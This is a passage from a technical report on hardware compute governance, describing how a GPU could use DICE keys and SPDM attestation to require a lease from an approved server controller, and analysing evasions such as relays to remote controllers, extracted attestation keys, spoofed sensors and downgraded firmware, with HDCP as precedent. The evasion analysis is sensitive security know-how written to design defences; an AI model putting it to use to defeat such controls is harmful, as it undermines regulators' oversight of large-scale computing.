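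A regulator could respond with a much lower cap. In the 20-server example, a cap of about 0.5 gigabits a second per server would hold ordinary training to 1% of its normal speed. For the compressed method, the cap would have to be about 2.5 megabits a second. A server could still answer text questions at that speed, since even 10,000 tokens a second use only about 0.3 megabits, but loading a new 70-billion-parameter model would take more than five days. Better compression would require an even lower cap. Any cap works only if the owner can't add a faster connection, so it depends more on binding than an ordinary network limit does.

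### The permitted network or the GPUs themselves

A switch-level limit can control only which machines use the permitted network. The servers depend on the switches only for an electrical connection, so the GPUs would work equally well on another network of the same speed.

Encrypted cluster formation adds cryptography only between the interlocks. An approved NIC can verify that it is communicating with another approved NIC, but the GPU behind it still accepts any network card. The encryption therefore keeps unapproved GPUs out of an approved cluster, but it doesn't stop an owner from replacing the approved NICs and building an unapproved cluster from the same GPUs.

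A limit on the permitted network can still be useful where someone other than the regulated party controls the hardware, as in a rented cloud. It could also help in a declared data center where inspectors can examine the cables and cards, perhaps with taps on the network. If the owner is free to rewire the building, the GPUs themselves would have to block data exchange with any network card that isn't authenticated as approved.

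## How could a GPU check the controller before it runs?

A GPU could start in a restricted state and run below full speed until its controller proved its identity and which firmware it was running. Industry standards already define most of the messages this check would need, but servers currently use them to let the management hardware check the GPU. For the GPU to check the controller, it would need new firmware, a key for verifying the rules it applies, and some way to stop the owner from skipping the check.

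### Keys that depend on firmware

A secret key stored permanently in a BMC would let the BMC prove that its hardware was genuine, but not that its firmware was, because altered firmware might be able to use the same key. DICE avoids this problem by deriving a device's keys from its firmware as well as from a hardware secret.

The industry standard for the first stage is Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024). Each device contains its own random value, the unique device secret. Every time the device starts, it goes through these steps:

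1. A small trusted component, the DICE engine, reads the device secret. No other part of the device can read it.
2. The engine computes a hash of the first code that the device is about to run.
3. It combines the secret and the hash into a new value, the compound device identifier (CDI).
4. It blocks access to the device secret and erases any traces of it from memory.
5. It starts the first code and gives it the CDI.

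One permitted formula for the third step is:

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first measured code, H is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard way to mix a secret key with a message. The calculation is one-way, so nobody can recover the device secret from the CDI.

The device gets the same CDI at every start as long as its code stays the same. If an owner changes even one line, the hash changes and the device gets an unrelated CDI. The altered code can't compute the old CDI or the keys derived from it, because the engine blocked access to the device secret before the code began to run. A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI, so whoever checks the device has to know which updates to accept.

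Later stages of the firmware can repeat the process. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes a version in which each piece of firmware gets an identity that depends on the device secret and on everything loaded before it. If a device loads programs A, B and C in that order, a change to B gives B and C new keys but doesn't affect A's.

An outside verifier can't see these secrets, so the device uses them to create key pairs and certificates. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates for one of the company's network cards. The first three come with the card's firmware image. The manufacturer adds the fourth and stores it in write-protected memory. The card generates the last two each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable code. The sixth contains a hash of the firmware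 that the card then runs, so anyone who checks the chain can tell which firmware the card loaded without requesting measurements. The card signs its measurements with the key for the sixth certificate.

DICE doesn't detect every change. An update to the DICE engine itself normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so a verifier has to trust the manufacturer to control such updates. The keys also reflect the code as the device loaded it, so an owner who exploits a flaw in running firmware, as NVIDIA's team did with MegaRAC, may leave them unchanged.

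### How SPDM works

DICE gives a device its keys, and SPDM defines how another device can check them. The device that asks is the Requester, and the device that answers is the Responder. In version 1.4 of the standard, DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a full exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The Requester asks which versions of SPDM the Responder supports.
2. The devices tell each other which optional features they have, such as signed measurements or secure sessions.
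3. They agree on the cryptographic algorithms to use.
4. The Requester asks for the Responder's certificates, which the Responder keeps in up to eight numbered slots. The Requester checks that the chain leads back to a root certificate that it trusts.
5. The Requester sends a challenge containing a nonce, a number that nobody else could have predicted. The Responder signs it with its private key. A device that has only copied someone else's certificates fails here, because it lacks the key.
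6. The Requester asks for measurements, which are usually hashes of the firmware and configuration. The Responder signs them together with another nonce.
7. The devices exchange temporary public values, from which both compute the same secret without ever sending it. The Responder signs its part so that the Requester knows which device it shares the secret with.
8. A final pair of messages confirms the keys and opens the session. The devices can then encrypt and authenticate what they send each other.

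Version 1.3.3 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) requires a device to support the messages for versions, capabilities and algorithms, but makes those for certificates, challenges, measurements and sessions optional. "Supports SPDM" on a data sheet therefore doesn't guarantee that a device can sign anything.

The nonce proves that the device signed its answer recently, but the measurements in that answer may be old. DMTF allows a Responder to return measurements from its last reset unless it declares that it always recomputes them. A GPU that relied on these measurements should accept only a controller that recomputes them.

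### Who checks whom today

In current practice, the server checks its components. Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) gives this job to the "platform", which can be the server, its BMC or a trusted outside service. GPUs, network cards and drives provide the evidence. Under the specification, a device is not responsible for verifying other devices attached to it.

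The platform can also enforce the result. It can hold the main PCIe connection in reset while it queries the devices over the sideband, then admit each device fully, admit it with reduced capacity, isolate it or disable it, depending on its response. This is close to what an off-die enforcement scheme needs, but the platform makes the decision, so the owner can remove the check by replacing the platform's BMC or moving the GPU to another machine.

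Software on the host can also act as the Requester. *spdm: Introduce library to authenticate devices* (Cameron and Wunner, 2024) proposes code that would let the Linux kernel authenticate attached devices.

NVIDIA's products use external roots of trust, the separate checking chips described earlier, and internal ones, which are part of the chip they protect.

| Product | Root of trust | What it can vouch for |
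|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | Internal, plus an external chip on some boards | GPU firmware and the flash memory that stores it |
| ConnectX-9 network card | Internal | Hardware configuration and firmware |
| BlueField DPU | Internal | The DPU's Arm processors and network circuits |
| BMC on a BlueField DPU | External | The BMC's firmware |
| GB200 switch tray | Several external chips | Firmware for the BMC, the host processor, a programmable chip and the NVLink switches |

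On the switch tray, the BMC is the Requester. It collects signed measurements from all the external chips, including the one that attests to the BMC's own firmware, and passes them to an outside verifier. The verifier chooses the nonce, so the BMC can't substitute an old report. NVIDIA has a second interface on which the nonce is optional. If it is missing, the BMC generates one itself, so an inspector should always supply one.

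BlueField DPUs work similarly. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, the client must provide a new 32-byte nonce for every request.

For the H100, the best public description is a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The GPU has three small security-related processors, the FSP, GSP and SEC2, which start in that order. If the board has an external root of trust, that chip starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware, which permanent code in the FSP then authenticates again. The GSP handles SPDM. One part of its software processes the messages and another signs them.

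All of NVIDIA's external roots of trust have certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate, and NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out alternatives from anyone else. The ConnectX-9 has NVIDIA's certificate chain in slot 0, but customers can add their own chains to other slots.

A regulator could therefore put its own certificate on a ConnectX-9 to mark it as an approved controller. For a BMC behind one of NVIDIA's external chips, the regulator would have to accept NVIDIA's certificate as proof of the hardware and keep its own list of approved devices.

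### What mutual authentication allows

The first version of SPDM, from December 2019, let only the Requester authenticate the Responder. According to Intel (2022), version 1.1 added mutual authentication in August 2020. A GPU acting as Responder to a BMC can therefore, in principle, also require the BMC to authenticate itself.

The GPU can check the BMC while the two devices set up a session. The BMC begins the key exchange, and the GPU sets a field in its reply to request that the BMC authenticate itself. The BMC sends its certificates, unless the GPU already has them, and signs a record of the exchange in its last message. If the signature or certificates are wrong, the GPU can refuse to complete the session. The feature is optional, and both devices have to support it.

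Mutual authentication would let the GPU identify the BMC it was connected to, but not necessarily the firmware the BMC was running. DMTF lists ten kinds of request that a Responder may send back to a Requester, and a request for measurements isn't one of them.

A designer could get around this restriction in at least three ways:

- The GPU could open a second connection in which it was the Requester. Version 1.3.3 explicitly allows two devices to question each other over separate connections. Some management wiring lets only one device start an exchange, however, so the GPU might need a different link.
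- If the BMC had a DICE chain like the ConnectX-9's, the GPU could read the firmware hashes from its certificates.
- Once a session was open, the BMC could send signed measurements over it as ordinary data, using a nonce from the GPU.

The second connection looks like the simplest choice, because the GPU could then use the standard measurement request without anyone having to define a new message.

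NVIDIA's attestation guides for its switch trays, network cards and DPUs don't describe a GPU that authenticates a BMC or NIC. The forum thread on the H100 discusses the GPU only as a Responder. An undocumented feature could still exist, but a regulator would need NVIDIA to confirm it.

A device needs different code to ask the questions than to answer them, and even security firmware may lack the code for asking. *SPDM — Security & Attestation*, an unofficial guide to OpenPRoT's firmware, lists only the Responder role, which answers, as implemented, and lists secure sessions as planned.

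A newer standard, the SPDM Authorization Specification, comes closer to letting a device accept or refuse its controller's commands. Version 1.0 is dated December 2025 (DMTF, *All Published Versions of DSP0289*, 2025). The specification lets a device verify that a requester has permission to use protected functions (DMTF, *Now Available*), such as installing certificates and activating new firmware (DMTF slides, 2025). The device stores credentials, each with a policy on what that credential can authorize.

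A GPU maker could presumably treat full-speed computation as another protected function. But the examples are occasional administrative commands, whereas a lease would have to control something the GPU does all the time.

### A protocol for the GPU

The hypothetical design below uses a BMC as the controller, but a NIC or DPU could take its place. An authority, such as a national regulator or a joint body created by a treaty, signs the policy that the GPU applies.

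1. The GPU goes through secure boot. Its security firmware turns on the memory and the management link but keeps most of the computing circuits off.
2. The host or the BMC gives the GPU the current policy. The GPU verifies the authority's signature and rejects any policy with a lower version number than one it has already accepted.
3. The GPU opens an SPDM connection to the BMC, with the GPU as the Requester. It goes no further if the BMC can't sign its measurements or recompute them on request.
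4. The GPU asks for the BMC's certificates. It checks that they lead to a root certificate named in the policy and that the policy doesn't list this BMC as revoked.
5. The GPU sends a new nonce and asks for all the BMC's measurements. The BMC returns them with a signature that also covers the nonce.
6. The GPU verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the policy's list of acceptable firmware.
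7. The two devices open a session. The BMC signs its part with a key that depends on the firmware the GPU has just checked, and it authenticates the GPU in return.
8. The BMC sends a lease over the session. The lease names the GPU, how long it may run and any limits on its performance.
9. The GPU turns on the permitted circuits and starts a timer.
10. Before the lease runs out, the GPU repeats steps 5 and 6 with a new nonce. If the BMC passes, it sends a new lease.
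11. If renewal fails, the GPU keeps trying until the lease expires. It then gives its software a few minutes to save its work and returns to the restricted state, from which it can try again.

A reset erases both the session and the lease, so the owner can't extend a lease by restarting the GPU.

If a lease lasted an hour and the GPU renewed it every 20 minutes, an owner who disconnected the BMC would get between 40 and 60 more minutes of computation, plus the few minutes for saving work. If the BMC's certificates took up 5 kilobytes and the management link carried 400 kilobits a second, sending them would take about a tenth of a second. For renewals, the BMC would need to send only new measurements.

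SPDM could help between renewals because the GPU, when it opens the session, can require the BMC to end it if an update changes the BMC's measured firmware. SPDM also defines a heartbeat, a regular message that keeps a session open, but the Responder, which is the BMC in this design, sets the interval and may turn the heartbeat off. The GPU would therefore need its own timer.

Step 7 is harder if a separate chip signs the measurements of the BMC's firmware, as on NVIDIA's switch trays. The BMC would still issue the lease, so the GPU could verify that an approved firmware image existed but not that this firmware had sent the lease. One solution is to let the external chip hold the session keys and issue leases only while the BMC's firmware matches the policy. Another is to give the BMC its own DICE keys.

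The table shows how the protocol would respond to the ways of escaping a controller that came up earlier.

| What the owner does | What the GPU does |
|---|---|
| Removes the BMC, or moves the GPU to a machine without one | Stays restricted, or becomes restricted when the lease expires |
| Installs a lookalike BMC | Rejects it at step 4, or at step 6 if it has copied genuine certificates |
| Loads altered firmware onto the genuine BMC | Rejects it, because its firmware isn't on the list |
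| Loads an old firmware version with a known flaw | Rejects it if the GPU has a policy that excludes that version |
| Cuts the BMC off from the outside world | Keeps running if the BMC can issue leases by itself, but stops if the authority has to sign them |
| Exploits a flaw in the BMC's running firmware | May keep running, because the measurements can still look normal |
| Tampers with a power sensor | Keeps running, because the BMC is genuine but has false information |

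The protocol protects well against removing or replacing the controller, which was the main weakness of off-die enforcement. It protects much less well when someone has taken over a genuine controller or fed it false information. It is also vulnerable to relays and stolen keys, which can produce valid signatures from somewhere other than the GPU's own controller.

Much of the protocol uses documented features, but the parts that would actually stop the GPU from running are inference.

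| Part of the design | What is already documented | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted start | A server can hold a device in reset until it passes a check | A GPU that restricts itself |
| Certificates and measurements | SPDM defines them, and NVIDIA's roots of trust provide them | Code that lets the GPU ask for them, and a link on which it can do so |
| Comparison with a policy | Servers can compare measurements with a reference list | The same comparison inside the GPU |
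| Session | SPDM defines sessions with mutual authentication | Support in both the GPU and the controller |
| Lease | The authorization standard covers permission for protected functions | A lease format, a timer and circuits that obey it |

### What the GPU would have to contain

The GPU would first need a trust anchor, a public key or certificate that it accepts without further proof. The obvious choice is the authority's key. The manufacturer could write a hash of that key into fuses, which changes to the host's software would not affect. The GPU would also need root certificates for every company that makes approved controllers, since many servers have BMCs from companies other than NVIDIA. Those certificates could be part of the signed policy, which is much easier to change than fuses.

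A permanent key has to remain secure for as long as the GPU is useful. NVIDIA's switch trays use 96-byte signatures of a type that a large quantum computer could eventually forge. Version 1.4 of SPDM adds quantum-resistant signatures, which range from 2,420 bytes to almost 50 kilobytes. Their size isn't a serious obstacle, because even the largest would take about a second to send at 400 kilobits a second.

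The list of acceptable firmware could be small as well. The firmware hashes on NVIDIA's switch trays and ConnectX-9 cards are 48 bytes long. A list with one hash for each of the 282 firmware versions in Moore's study would take about 14 kilobytes, or about 140 if each version needed ten hashes. Keeping the list current would be harder, because the authority would have to review every new release before servers could install it.

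The authority might want to name a particular controller for each GPU, which would stop an owner from swapping one approved BMC for another. The authority would then have to issue a new policy whenever a BMC failed. The Open Compute Project mentions a simpler way to recognize a device: accept whatever is present on first use and check for changes afterward. That would work poorly here because the owner would decide which controller the GPU encountered first.

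Revocation, the withdrawal of trust from a device or firmware version, requires more than a list. A GPU that stores the highest policy version it has received will reject older ones, but its owner could withhold newer policies. The specification for servers doesn't solve this problem because it lets the device's owner revoke the attestation key, and here the owner is the party the rules are meant to constrain.

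The GPU could require proof that its policy was current. It would generate a nonce, which the BMC would pass to the authority. The authority would sign the nonce together with the latest version number, and the GPU would reject any earlier policy. The GPU could detect an old reply without checking the date, because the reply would contain the wrong nonce.

The GPU would still need a rule for when to check the controller. If it checked only at startup, an owner could avoid further checks by never restarting it. If it checked after 30 days of operation but lost the count at each restart, an owner could avoid the check by restarting it every 29 days. So the GPU would have to check at every start and at regular intervals, or keep a count that survived restarts. Checking at every start would make each restart depend on the authority, while keeping a count would require a counter that the owner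 couldn't turn back. Counting every hour for five years takes about 43,800 steps, so protected rewritable memory would probably be more practical than one fuse per step.

The memory that holds the counter should be on the GPU's die, or in a chip that the GPU authenticates. On an H100 board with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware. If the counter were in this flash, an owner might replace the chip and the flash together and restore an earlier count.

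A lease timer is simpler because it only has to measure the time since the last renewal, and a reset ends the lease anyway. The GPU could time the lease with an internal oscillator, since the owner might be able to slow down a clock signal from the board.

Finally, the check has to run where the host can't bypass it, which rules out the driver, because the owner could install a different one. On an H100-like GPU, the GSP would be a natural place for the SPDM part, because it already handles those messages. The FSP starts earlier, so it might be a better place for the switch that turns on the computing circuits. A failure in the GSP would then leave the circuits off. This arrangement is a guess based on the published start-up order, and NVIDIA might have reasons to do it differently.

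Secure boot would stop the owner from removing the check from the firmware, but NVIDIA has also signed earlier versions that don't include the check. If the GPU still accepted one of them, the owner could install it and run the GPU without a controller. The update that added the check would therefore also have to make the GPU permanently reject older firmware.

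## What can go wrong with a GPU that demands an attested peer?

A valid signature from an approved controller doesn't show that the controller is in the same server as the GPU, or that it can observe what the GPU is doing. An owner might also use one controller to attest for thousands of GPUs, or extract the controller's key and use that instead. Pairing each GPU with a particular controller would make most of these tricks harder, but it wouldn't help if someone had disconnected the controller's sensors. Any mandatory check also adds another way for honest owners' GPUs to stop working.

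### A genuine controller somewhere else

In a relay, someone passes a challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns its answer as if the device were local. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) traces the idea to a puzzle that Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays correspondence chess against two grandmasters and sends each one's moves to the other. She needs no skill, and she will either win one game or draw both.

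An owner could relay a GPU's challenges to an approved BMC in another building. The nonce would be fresh, and the signature and measurements would be genuine. Encrypting the session wouldn't help, because a relay can carry messages without reading them.

Security researchers call this problem a cuckoo attack when it involves TPMs. *simTPM* (2019) explains that the verifier can tell that it is communicating with a genuine TPM, but not whether that TPM is the intended one. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) adds that a direct cable doesn't solve this, because the device at the other end may have a second connection to an accomplice.

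Signing is too slow for the GPU to detect a remote controller by timing its answer. Light covers about 200 km of optical fiber in a millisecond, so a message can reach a controller 100 km away and return in 1 ms. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) found that a hardware TPM took about 550 ms to produce a signed report, and a software version about 300 ms. If the normal signing time varies by even 1 ms, the GPU can't distinguish a controller in its own server from one 100 km away. A controller in a building 1 km away would add only 0.01 ms.

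Distance bounding avoids this by removing the slow calculation from the part that the GPU times. A common version works as follows:

1. The GPU and the controller use a shared key to compute two secret lists of bits. They can take as long as they need.
2. The GPU sends one random bit. The controller immediately returns the next bit from the first or second list, depending on which bit it received.
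3. The GPU times the reply and repeats the exchange, perhaps 64 times.

To answer in time, a relay has to guess the GPU's bit before receiving it. With the usual guessing strategy, each reply is right three quarters of the time, so the chance that all 64 are right is about 1 in 100 million.

The timing has to be extremely accurate because a signal in a wire travels roughly 20 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of error allows the controller to be 10 cm farther away. The management wiring is far too slow. At 400 kilobits a second, a single bit lasts 2.5 microseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 250 meters and back. The GPU and controller would need a dedicated fast connection and special circuits at both ends, which a firmware update can't provide. HDCP, the copy protection for video links, has a much coarser timing check. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues also point out that distance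 doesn't identify a device, so a spare controller in the next slot would pass.

For existing hardware, a better defense is to configure the GPU in advance to accept only a specific controller. *simTPM* lists knowing the right TPM's public key in advance as one of the two preferred remedies, along with a hardwired connection. The owner could still move that controller to another building, but could no longer substitute a spare.

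How much this matters depends on whether the controller relies on its own measurements of the server. Readings that the GPU signs and sends over the session arrive intact from any distance, but a distant BMC that takes its own readings would measure the power and temperature of the wrong server.

A NIC has a stronger defense against a relay because the GPU could encrypt all its outgoing data so that only the approved NIC could read it. PCIe already has an optional standard for encrypting the link. With the data encrypted, a relay would have to carry the entire stream, up to 400 gigabits a second for each GPU, to the genuine card, which would apply its limits as usual. The GPU would also have to refuse to exchange data by any other path. A BMC can't use this defense because the GPU's working data never passes through it.

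Two recent designs prevent relays by tying pieces of evidence to the same machine. In one of them, *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs on the same machine derive the same key from its hardware. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it, so if someone relays the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. A GPU and a BMC are separate chips with no hardware secret in common, so this method would work for them only if someone gave them a shared secret.

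Rezabek and colleagues link a virtual machine's attestation to the TPM of the computer it runs on. The attestation includes a hash of the TPM's key, and the cloud company certifies the TPM. They assume that the cloud company protects the hardware and that the attacker can only change software. Their design would suit a regulator who trusts cloud companies but not their customers, but it protects much less against an owner who can open the server.

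### One controller for many GPUs

A BMC normally serves the eight GPUs in its server, but nothing in the basic protocol limits it to eight. If a signed report takes 0.55 seconds and each GPU needs a new one every 20 minutes, one BMC could keep about 2,200 GPUs running. An owner with a relay could remove the BMCs from more than 270 servers and keep a single genuine one.

The approved firmware could refuse to issue a lease to a ninth GPU. Since the GPU checks the firmware, it could rely on this limit unless someone had exploited a flaw. The BMC would have to keep its list of current leases in protected memory. If each restart erased the list, the BMC could serve a new group of eight GPUs each time.

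Counting can also lock out honest users. NVIDIA's software for virtual GPUs, which let virtual machines share a physical GPU, takes licenses from a common pool. According to NVIDIA's *When a licensed client deployed by using VMware instant clone technology*, a virtual machine deleted without a clean shutdown doesn't return its license, so the pool can run out. One-hour leases would limit this problem by freeing a crashed GPU's place within the hour.

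Pairwise keys are a stronger defense. When a manufacturer assembles a server, each GPU and its BMC could agree on a secret that no other pair has. The GPU would then accept leases only from that BMC. As with a policy that names each GPU's controller, someone would have to authorize a new pairing after every repair. If the owner could authorize pairings alone, they could pair one BMC with any number of GPUs in turn.

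A registry of pairings would help an authority notice duplicates. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of attestation keys, so a verifier can see whether the same key appears twice. Duplicates can also be accidental, since an operator who copies a virtual machine may copy its key with it.

One way to run such a registry would be for an authority to sign a certificate naming each GPU and its controller. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a similar system, in which an organization signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of each processor it manages. Checking the certificate added about 5 ms to attestation in Sakurai's tests, and the organization could revoke it without waiting for the chip maker.

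Sakurai contrasts this with the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared registry of where machines are. Its members add a machine only after costly checks, such as visiting it in person, and a majority vote. That may suit rivals who don't trust any single authority, but it would be awkward for a data center that replaces several controllers a week.

### Stolen keys

Pairing relies on the controller's private key staying secret. Research from 2025 showed that people with physical access can extract attestation keys from server processors far more cheaply than experts had thought.

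The attacks targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that keep data secret even from the computer's operating system. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) observed the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory using less than $1,000 of equipment, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They recovered attestation keys from Intel machines that still had fully trusted status, then used them to sign reports for software with no protection. A related attack called WireTap, on an older type of memory, took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

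Intel (2025) responded that its products were still not designed to protect against physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update, so they expect the problem to last.

They also found that they could present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI software without any TEE protection. The key they had stolen was Intel's. The GPU's evidence was genuine, but it wasn't securely tied to the computer that presented it, so the attack was in effect a relay with the GPU as the distant device.

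These results don't carry over directly to an off-die controller. The Intel keys were vulnerable because the processor worked with them in memory outside the chip. A root-of-trust chip whose keys never leave its own silicon would not have this weakness. But a BMC such as the AST2600 runs its software from separate memory chips, so any keys the software uses might be exposed in a similar way. If a server has an external root-of-trust chip, it is therefore safer to keep the session keys in that chip than in the BMC.

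Attackers might also be able to extract the keys inside a GPU with specialized laboratory equipment, according to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026).

Pairing limits the damage from a stolen controller key to the eight GPUs in one server. Without it, software with one stolen key could approve any number of GPUs, much as HDCP's leaked master key undermined the whole system. To free 100,000 paired GPUs, an owner would have to extract 12,500 keys. If each took 45 minutes, as in the WireTap attack, extracting them all would take about 9,400 hours, or less than five years for one full-time worker. That labor is cheap for anyone who can afford such a cluster, so pairing is not enough if the keys are easy to extract.

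The controller would also need a chip that resists key extraction, or a tamper-responsive enclosure. The authority could revoke a stolen key only if it learned of the theft. A registry would reveal the theft if the key were in use at two places at once, but not if the owner used it only with its original GPUs.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small manufacturing differences, which are harder for a thief to copy than a key. In their test, the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. The verifier sends a seed, a number that changes the conditions of the race, so the owner can't reuse an old answer.

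The test was run ten times with each of two seeds on 24 rented H200 GPUs, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the reference for trying to recognize the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised accuracy to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

This is a promising result from a small sample. Even if the 98.8% accuracy held for 100,000 GPUs, one round of tests would misidentify about 1,200 of them. Tee and Happel also haven't established whether fingerprints stay the same as GPUs age, move or change temperature, or whether an owner could simulate one quickly enough to pass. Above all, the method could help a controller or an inspector detect a substitute GPU, but it doesn't help the GPU identify its controller.

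### A genuine controller that sees nothing

A controller can be in the right server, with its key intact, and still observe nothing useful because its power sensor is disconnected or its network cable is unplugged. Even then, it would pass every check of its identity and firmware.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues give an example from outside data centers. The host of a confidential meeting wants proof that everyone's phone has its microphone off, and each phone keeps a secure log of when its microphone was on. An attendee can record the meeting on one phone and supply the accurate log of a second phone, whose microphone is off.

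The best response is to make the lease depend on sensor readings as well as identity. The controller's firmware could refuse to renew a lease unless every expected sensor was sending readings that agreed with the GPU's own. Requiring the authority to sign leases, as described earlier, would deal with a cut network connection.

A harder case is a sensor that works but is attached to something other than the GPU. The GPU could vary its power use in a random pattern for a few seconds and send the pattern to the BMC over the encrypted session. The BMC would check whether its sensor had recorded the same pattern. This check would expose a disconnected sensor, a sensor on another GPU and a BMC in another building.

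This test is untried, like the earlier one that combined a matrix puzzle with a server meter, and an owner could try to imitate the power swings with other equipment. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe a similar weakness in a scheme that asks a device to photograph its surroundings: an attacker can use a screen to show the same scene to a distant device. Copying the power swings would at least require extra electronics for every server. The test would also interrupt the GPU's work, so it might be best to run it only at startup.

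### How often honest owners' GPUs would stop

A server can often continue computing after its BMC fails, but not if its GPUs need a lease from that BMC.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs and one controller for every eight, or 12,500 controllers. If 2% of the controllers fail each year, there will be 250 outages affecting 2,000 GPUs. If each repair takes a day, the cluster loses 2,000 of its 36.5 million GPU-days a year, or about 0.005% of its capacity.

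The loss is larger if all the GPUs are working on one training job, because the whole job may have to stop while the operator replaces a server. A failure would occur every 35 hours on average. If each one stopped the job for ten minutes, the cluster would lose about 42 hours a year, or 0.5% of its time. With the one-hour lease described earlier, the operator would have at least 40 minutes' warning.

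These losses look tolerable. At the same failure rate, a cluster the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3 would have about six controller failures in 54 days. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in a period that long. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would accept cost increases of 1–2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required it.

A fault that affects every controller at once would be much worse. Suppose the authority has to sign each renewal and its servers are down for six hours. With one-hour leases, all 100,000 GPUs would stop for at least five hours, a loss of at least 500,000 GPU-hours. The 250 separate controller failures would waste only 48,000 GPU-hours in a year, not counting interruptions to a shared job.

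Ordinary mistakes can cause such faults. NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* describes a problem that occurs when the clocks of a machine and its license server differ by more than ten minutes, often because one of them did not adjust for daylight saving time. The GPU protocol would avoid this fault because it relies on nonces and elapsed time, but using certificates with expiry dates would reintroduce it.

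### Stopping, continuing or allowing a grace period

A designer has to decide what a GPU does when it can't renew its lease. It can stop when the lease expires (fail closed), keep running (fail open), or keep running for a limited grace period at full or reduced speed.

NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes a working example of a grace period. Without a license, a virtual GPU runs normally for the first 20 minutes after its virtual machine starts. Programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, then slow down, and they stop working 24 hours after the start. Software enforces these limits. A GPU that enforced a similar rule against its owner would have to do so in its own firmware and keep a record, across restarts, of how much of the grace period it had used.

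| If renewal fails | Effect of one broken controller | What an evader gains | What an attacker who wants an outage gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Eight GPUs stop when the lease expires | Only the rest of the lease | Can stop eight GPUs by disabling a controller, or all of them by disabling the authority |
| Fail open | No GPUs stop | Unlimited computing after disconnecting the controller | Nothing |
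| 24-hour grace period at full speed | No GPUs stop if the repair takes less than a day | A day of computing for each grace period | Has to keep the fault going for more than a day |
| 24-hour grace period at a tenth of full speed | Eight GPUs slow down | A tenth as much computing | Can slow the cluster quickly, but needs more than a day to stop it |

Failing open would defeat the purpose of the check, since the owner could escape it by unplugging the controller. Failing closed best prevents evasion, but it would make the authority's signing service an attractive target for hostile states or criminal groups.

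A full-speed grace period gives the owner of a large cluster a great deal of computation. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, can perform 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a day, more than Marin planned for its entire training run. If the GPUs instead ran at full speed for 20 minutes and at a tenth of that speed for the rest of the day, they would perform about 4 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than Covenant-72B's training run used.

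The GPU could also limit how often it allows a grace period. In the illustration, if failures are independent, only two or three of the 12,500 controllers would be in servers that had a second failure in the same year. One day of grace per GPU per year would therefore cover nearly all honest owners. If thousands of controllers in one data center stopped communicating together, the authority would notice within about an hour, though it might not be able to stop the computation before the grace period ended.

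Another option is to fail closed but fit two controllers in each server, either of which can renew the leases. If failures are independent and repairs take a day, a server somewhere in the cluster would have both controllers out of service at the same time less than once every 30 years. The data center would have to replace 500 controllers a year instead of 250, and an owner trying to steal a key could attack either chip. A second controller also wouldn't help if the authority's service failed or a faulty update disabled both.

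To guard against failures of the authority, several organizations in different countries could each be allowed to sign renewals. An attacker would then have to disable all of them to block renewals, but an evader would need to corrupt or deceive only one. Requiring signatures from any two of five organizations would tolerate three failures and one corrupt signer.

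## What did HDCP show about authenticated links between components?

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) protects video from being copied on the cable between a player and a television. Its first version failed completely, because anyone who extracted the keys from about forty devices could work out the master secret behind all of them. The second version fixed this, but converter boxes still turned protected video into unprotected video, probably with genuine licensed parts. A scheme in which a GPU checks its controller could avoid such a master secret fairly easily. Misuse of genuine parts would be harder to prevent, though it would do less damage, because bypassing the controls on one GPU doesn't bypass them on any others.

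HDCP is a useful precedent because the player won't send protected video until the display proves it is an approved device. In the GPU protocol described earlier, the GPU takes the place of the player and the controller takes the place of the display. In both cases, one person may own both devices and want to defeat the check.

### How version 1 worked

Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) sets out version 1. The company, an Intel subsidiary, gives every device forty secret keys, each 56 bits long. It also gives the device a public selector, a string of 40 bits of which exactly twenty are ones. When someone connects a player to a display, the devices go through these steps:

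1. The player sends its selector and a nonce.
2. The display returns its own selector. The player checks that it contains twenty ones and isn't on a list of revoked devices.
3. Each device adds up its own secret keys at the positions where the other device's selector has a one. It keeps only the last 56 bits of the total.
4. If both devices have valid keys, the totals are equal. The display combines its total with the nonce and has a 16-bit result ready within 100 milliseconds, which the player compares with its own.
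5. The devices use the shared total to encrypt the video. About every two seconds, the player checks a new value from the display, and it treats the link as unauthenticated if the value is wrong.

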